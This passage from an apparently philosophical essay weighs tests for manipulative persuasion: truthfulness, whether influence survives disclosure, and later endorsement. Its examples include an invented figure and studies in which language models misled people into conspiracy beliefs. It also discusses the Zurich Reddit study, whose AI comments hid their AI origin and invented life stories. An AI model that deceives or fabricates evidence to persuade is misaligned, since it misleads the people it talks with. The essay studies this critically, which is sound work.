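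Truthfulness is a rule about process, but these results give even a welfarist good reason to adopt it. A developer can apply it without knowing who is in the conversation, what would be good for them, or how to classify emotional appeals. Checking claims at scale seems feasible, since for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims by 19 language models. But the rule wouldn't stop a chatbot from nagging Maya, or from making her feel guilty by repeating true things about her children.

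### Would the influence survive disclosure?

Some tests try to combine process and result. One, in the spirit of Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test, asks whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. Researchers can measure this as the share of the effect that survives:

S = (change with disclosure) / (change without disclosure)

For the conversations about conspiracy theories, S is 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.83, though the uncertainty in these numbers means S could be below 0.5. If Maya learned that the adviser had invented the figure about her colleagues, the figure would presumably no longer influence her, so S would be close to 0.

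The result depends on what people learn. Participants in *Just the Facts* learned that the AI would try to change their minds. A model that invented evidence might also pass that test, because knowing that someone wants to persuade you doesn't tell you that his facts are false. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, people learned that the model had misled them. Their belief had risen by 13.6 points, then fell to 5.8 points below where it began, so S would be −5.8 / 13.6, or about −0.43. That figure exaggerates the effect of disclosure alone, because another conversation also rebutted the false claims.

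The Reddit comments hid several things, including the use of AI and the fact that their life stories were invented. The researchers said that revealing the use of AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible", but that may be because the forum banned AI-generated comments and the moderators could have removed them, however persuasive they were. The finding of Boissin and colleagues suggests that arguments can persuade people about equally well whether they think a human or an AI is making them. But few readers would have given any weight to the testimony of a rape victim who they knew did not exist.

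Surviving disclosure isn't always a good sign. People who know that two lines in an optical illusion are the same length still see one as longer, and a frightening image may still frighten someone who knows why an advertiser chose it. The Commission likewise notes that a deceptive technique may still significantly affect people despite a notice telling them about it. Nagging is the clearest case, since it works without hiding anything. A high value of S can therefore mean either that the reasons are good or that the person can't resist.

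Disclosure is a better test if the person can also stop the influence, but the test then looks more like Korsgaard's version of the Kantian consent test than a measurement of results.

The test would also condemn some innocent secrecy if researchers applied it to every detail. Patients in a drug trial often agree not to know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo, because telling them would spoil the trial. This secrecy is innocent because they knew in advance what kind of secret the researchers would keep. The Zurich researchers could similarly have asked the forum's members whether they would accept some undisclosed AI comments during the coming year. Members would then have known that some comments might be fake, though not which ones. They might well have refused, but that would have been a reason not to run the study there.

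### Would she endorse it afterwards?

Another test is whether the person would approve of the influence when she looks back on it. This respects her judgment and allows for cases like Tonya's, where someone may be glad that a friend manipulated her.

When a person is asked whether she approves of a conversation, it matters what she knows about it. People whom a model had talked into a conspiracy theory rated its arguments more highly than did people it had talked out of one. If researchers had asked them then whether they approved of the conversation, many would probably have said yes. Such ratings, like the buttons users click to say whether an answer was helpful, can't detect a successful deception until the person learns what happened.

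Even then, her answer may reflect how things turned out. Suppose the adviser uses the invented figure on 100 clients. Saving 8% works out well for 80 of them, while 20 lose their jobs and wish they had kept the money. He then tells all of them what he did. If the 80 approve and the 20 don't, they are judging the result, and the endorsement test adds nothing to an effect criterion. If most of the 80 object as well, they are judging the method. Comparing the two groups is therefore more informative than counting how many clients approve overall.

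Some people's approval also proves little. Beth, for example, would judge her brainwashing by the values it gave her. Asking what she would have said beforehand is unfair to honest persuaders, as is scoring decisions by a person's earlier goals.

Disapproval also doesn't prove that someone was manipulated. Some participants in *Just the Facts* had friends and relatives who shared their theory. Someone in that position might lose his belief through good evidence and then quarrel with his family. He would have a reason to regret the conversation even though nobody had manipulated him.

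The best version of the test includes disclosure. We tell Maya exactly what the adviser did, before she knows how her pension will turn out, and let her change her contribution back. Then we ask whether she accepts his having used that method on her. This would catch the lie, and probably the inflated guilt. It would also catch a failed attempt to fool her, because she can object to the attempt itself. But it wouldn't catch slow damage she hasn't noticed, and it fails if she is so much under his influence that she approves of whatever he does.

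On this test, two clients might differ about the same method. Maya might not mind the late-night calls but never forgive the invented figure, while another client might feel the opposite. These differences are consistent with the view that a manipulator wrongs a person by taking a decision out of her hands, since each person can allow one method and refuse another. They fit Noggle's 1996 account less well. If the adviser degraded Maya by trying to lead her astray, he did so when he made the attempt, and her later approval could mean that she forgave him rather than that he did nothing wrong.
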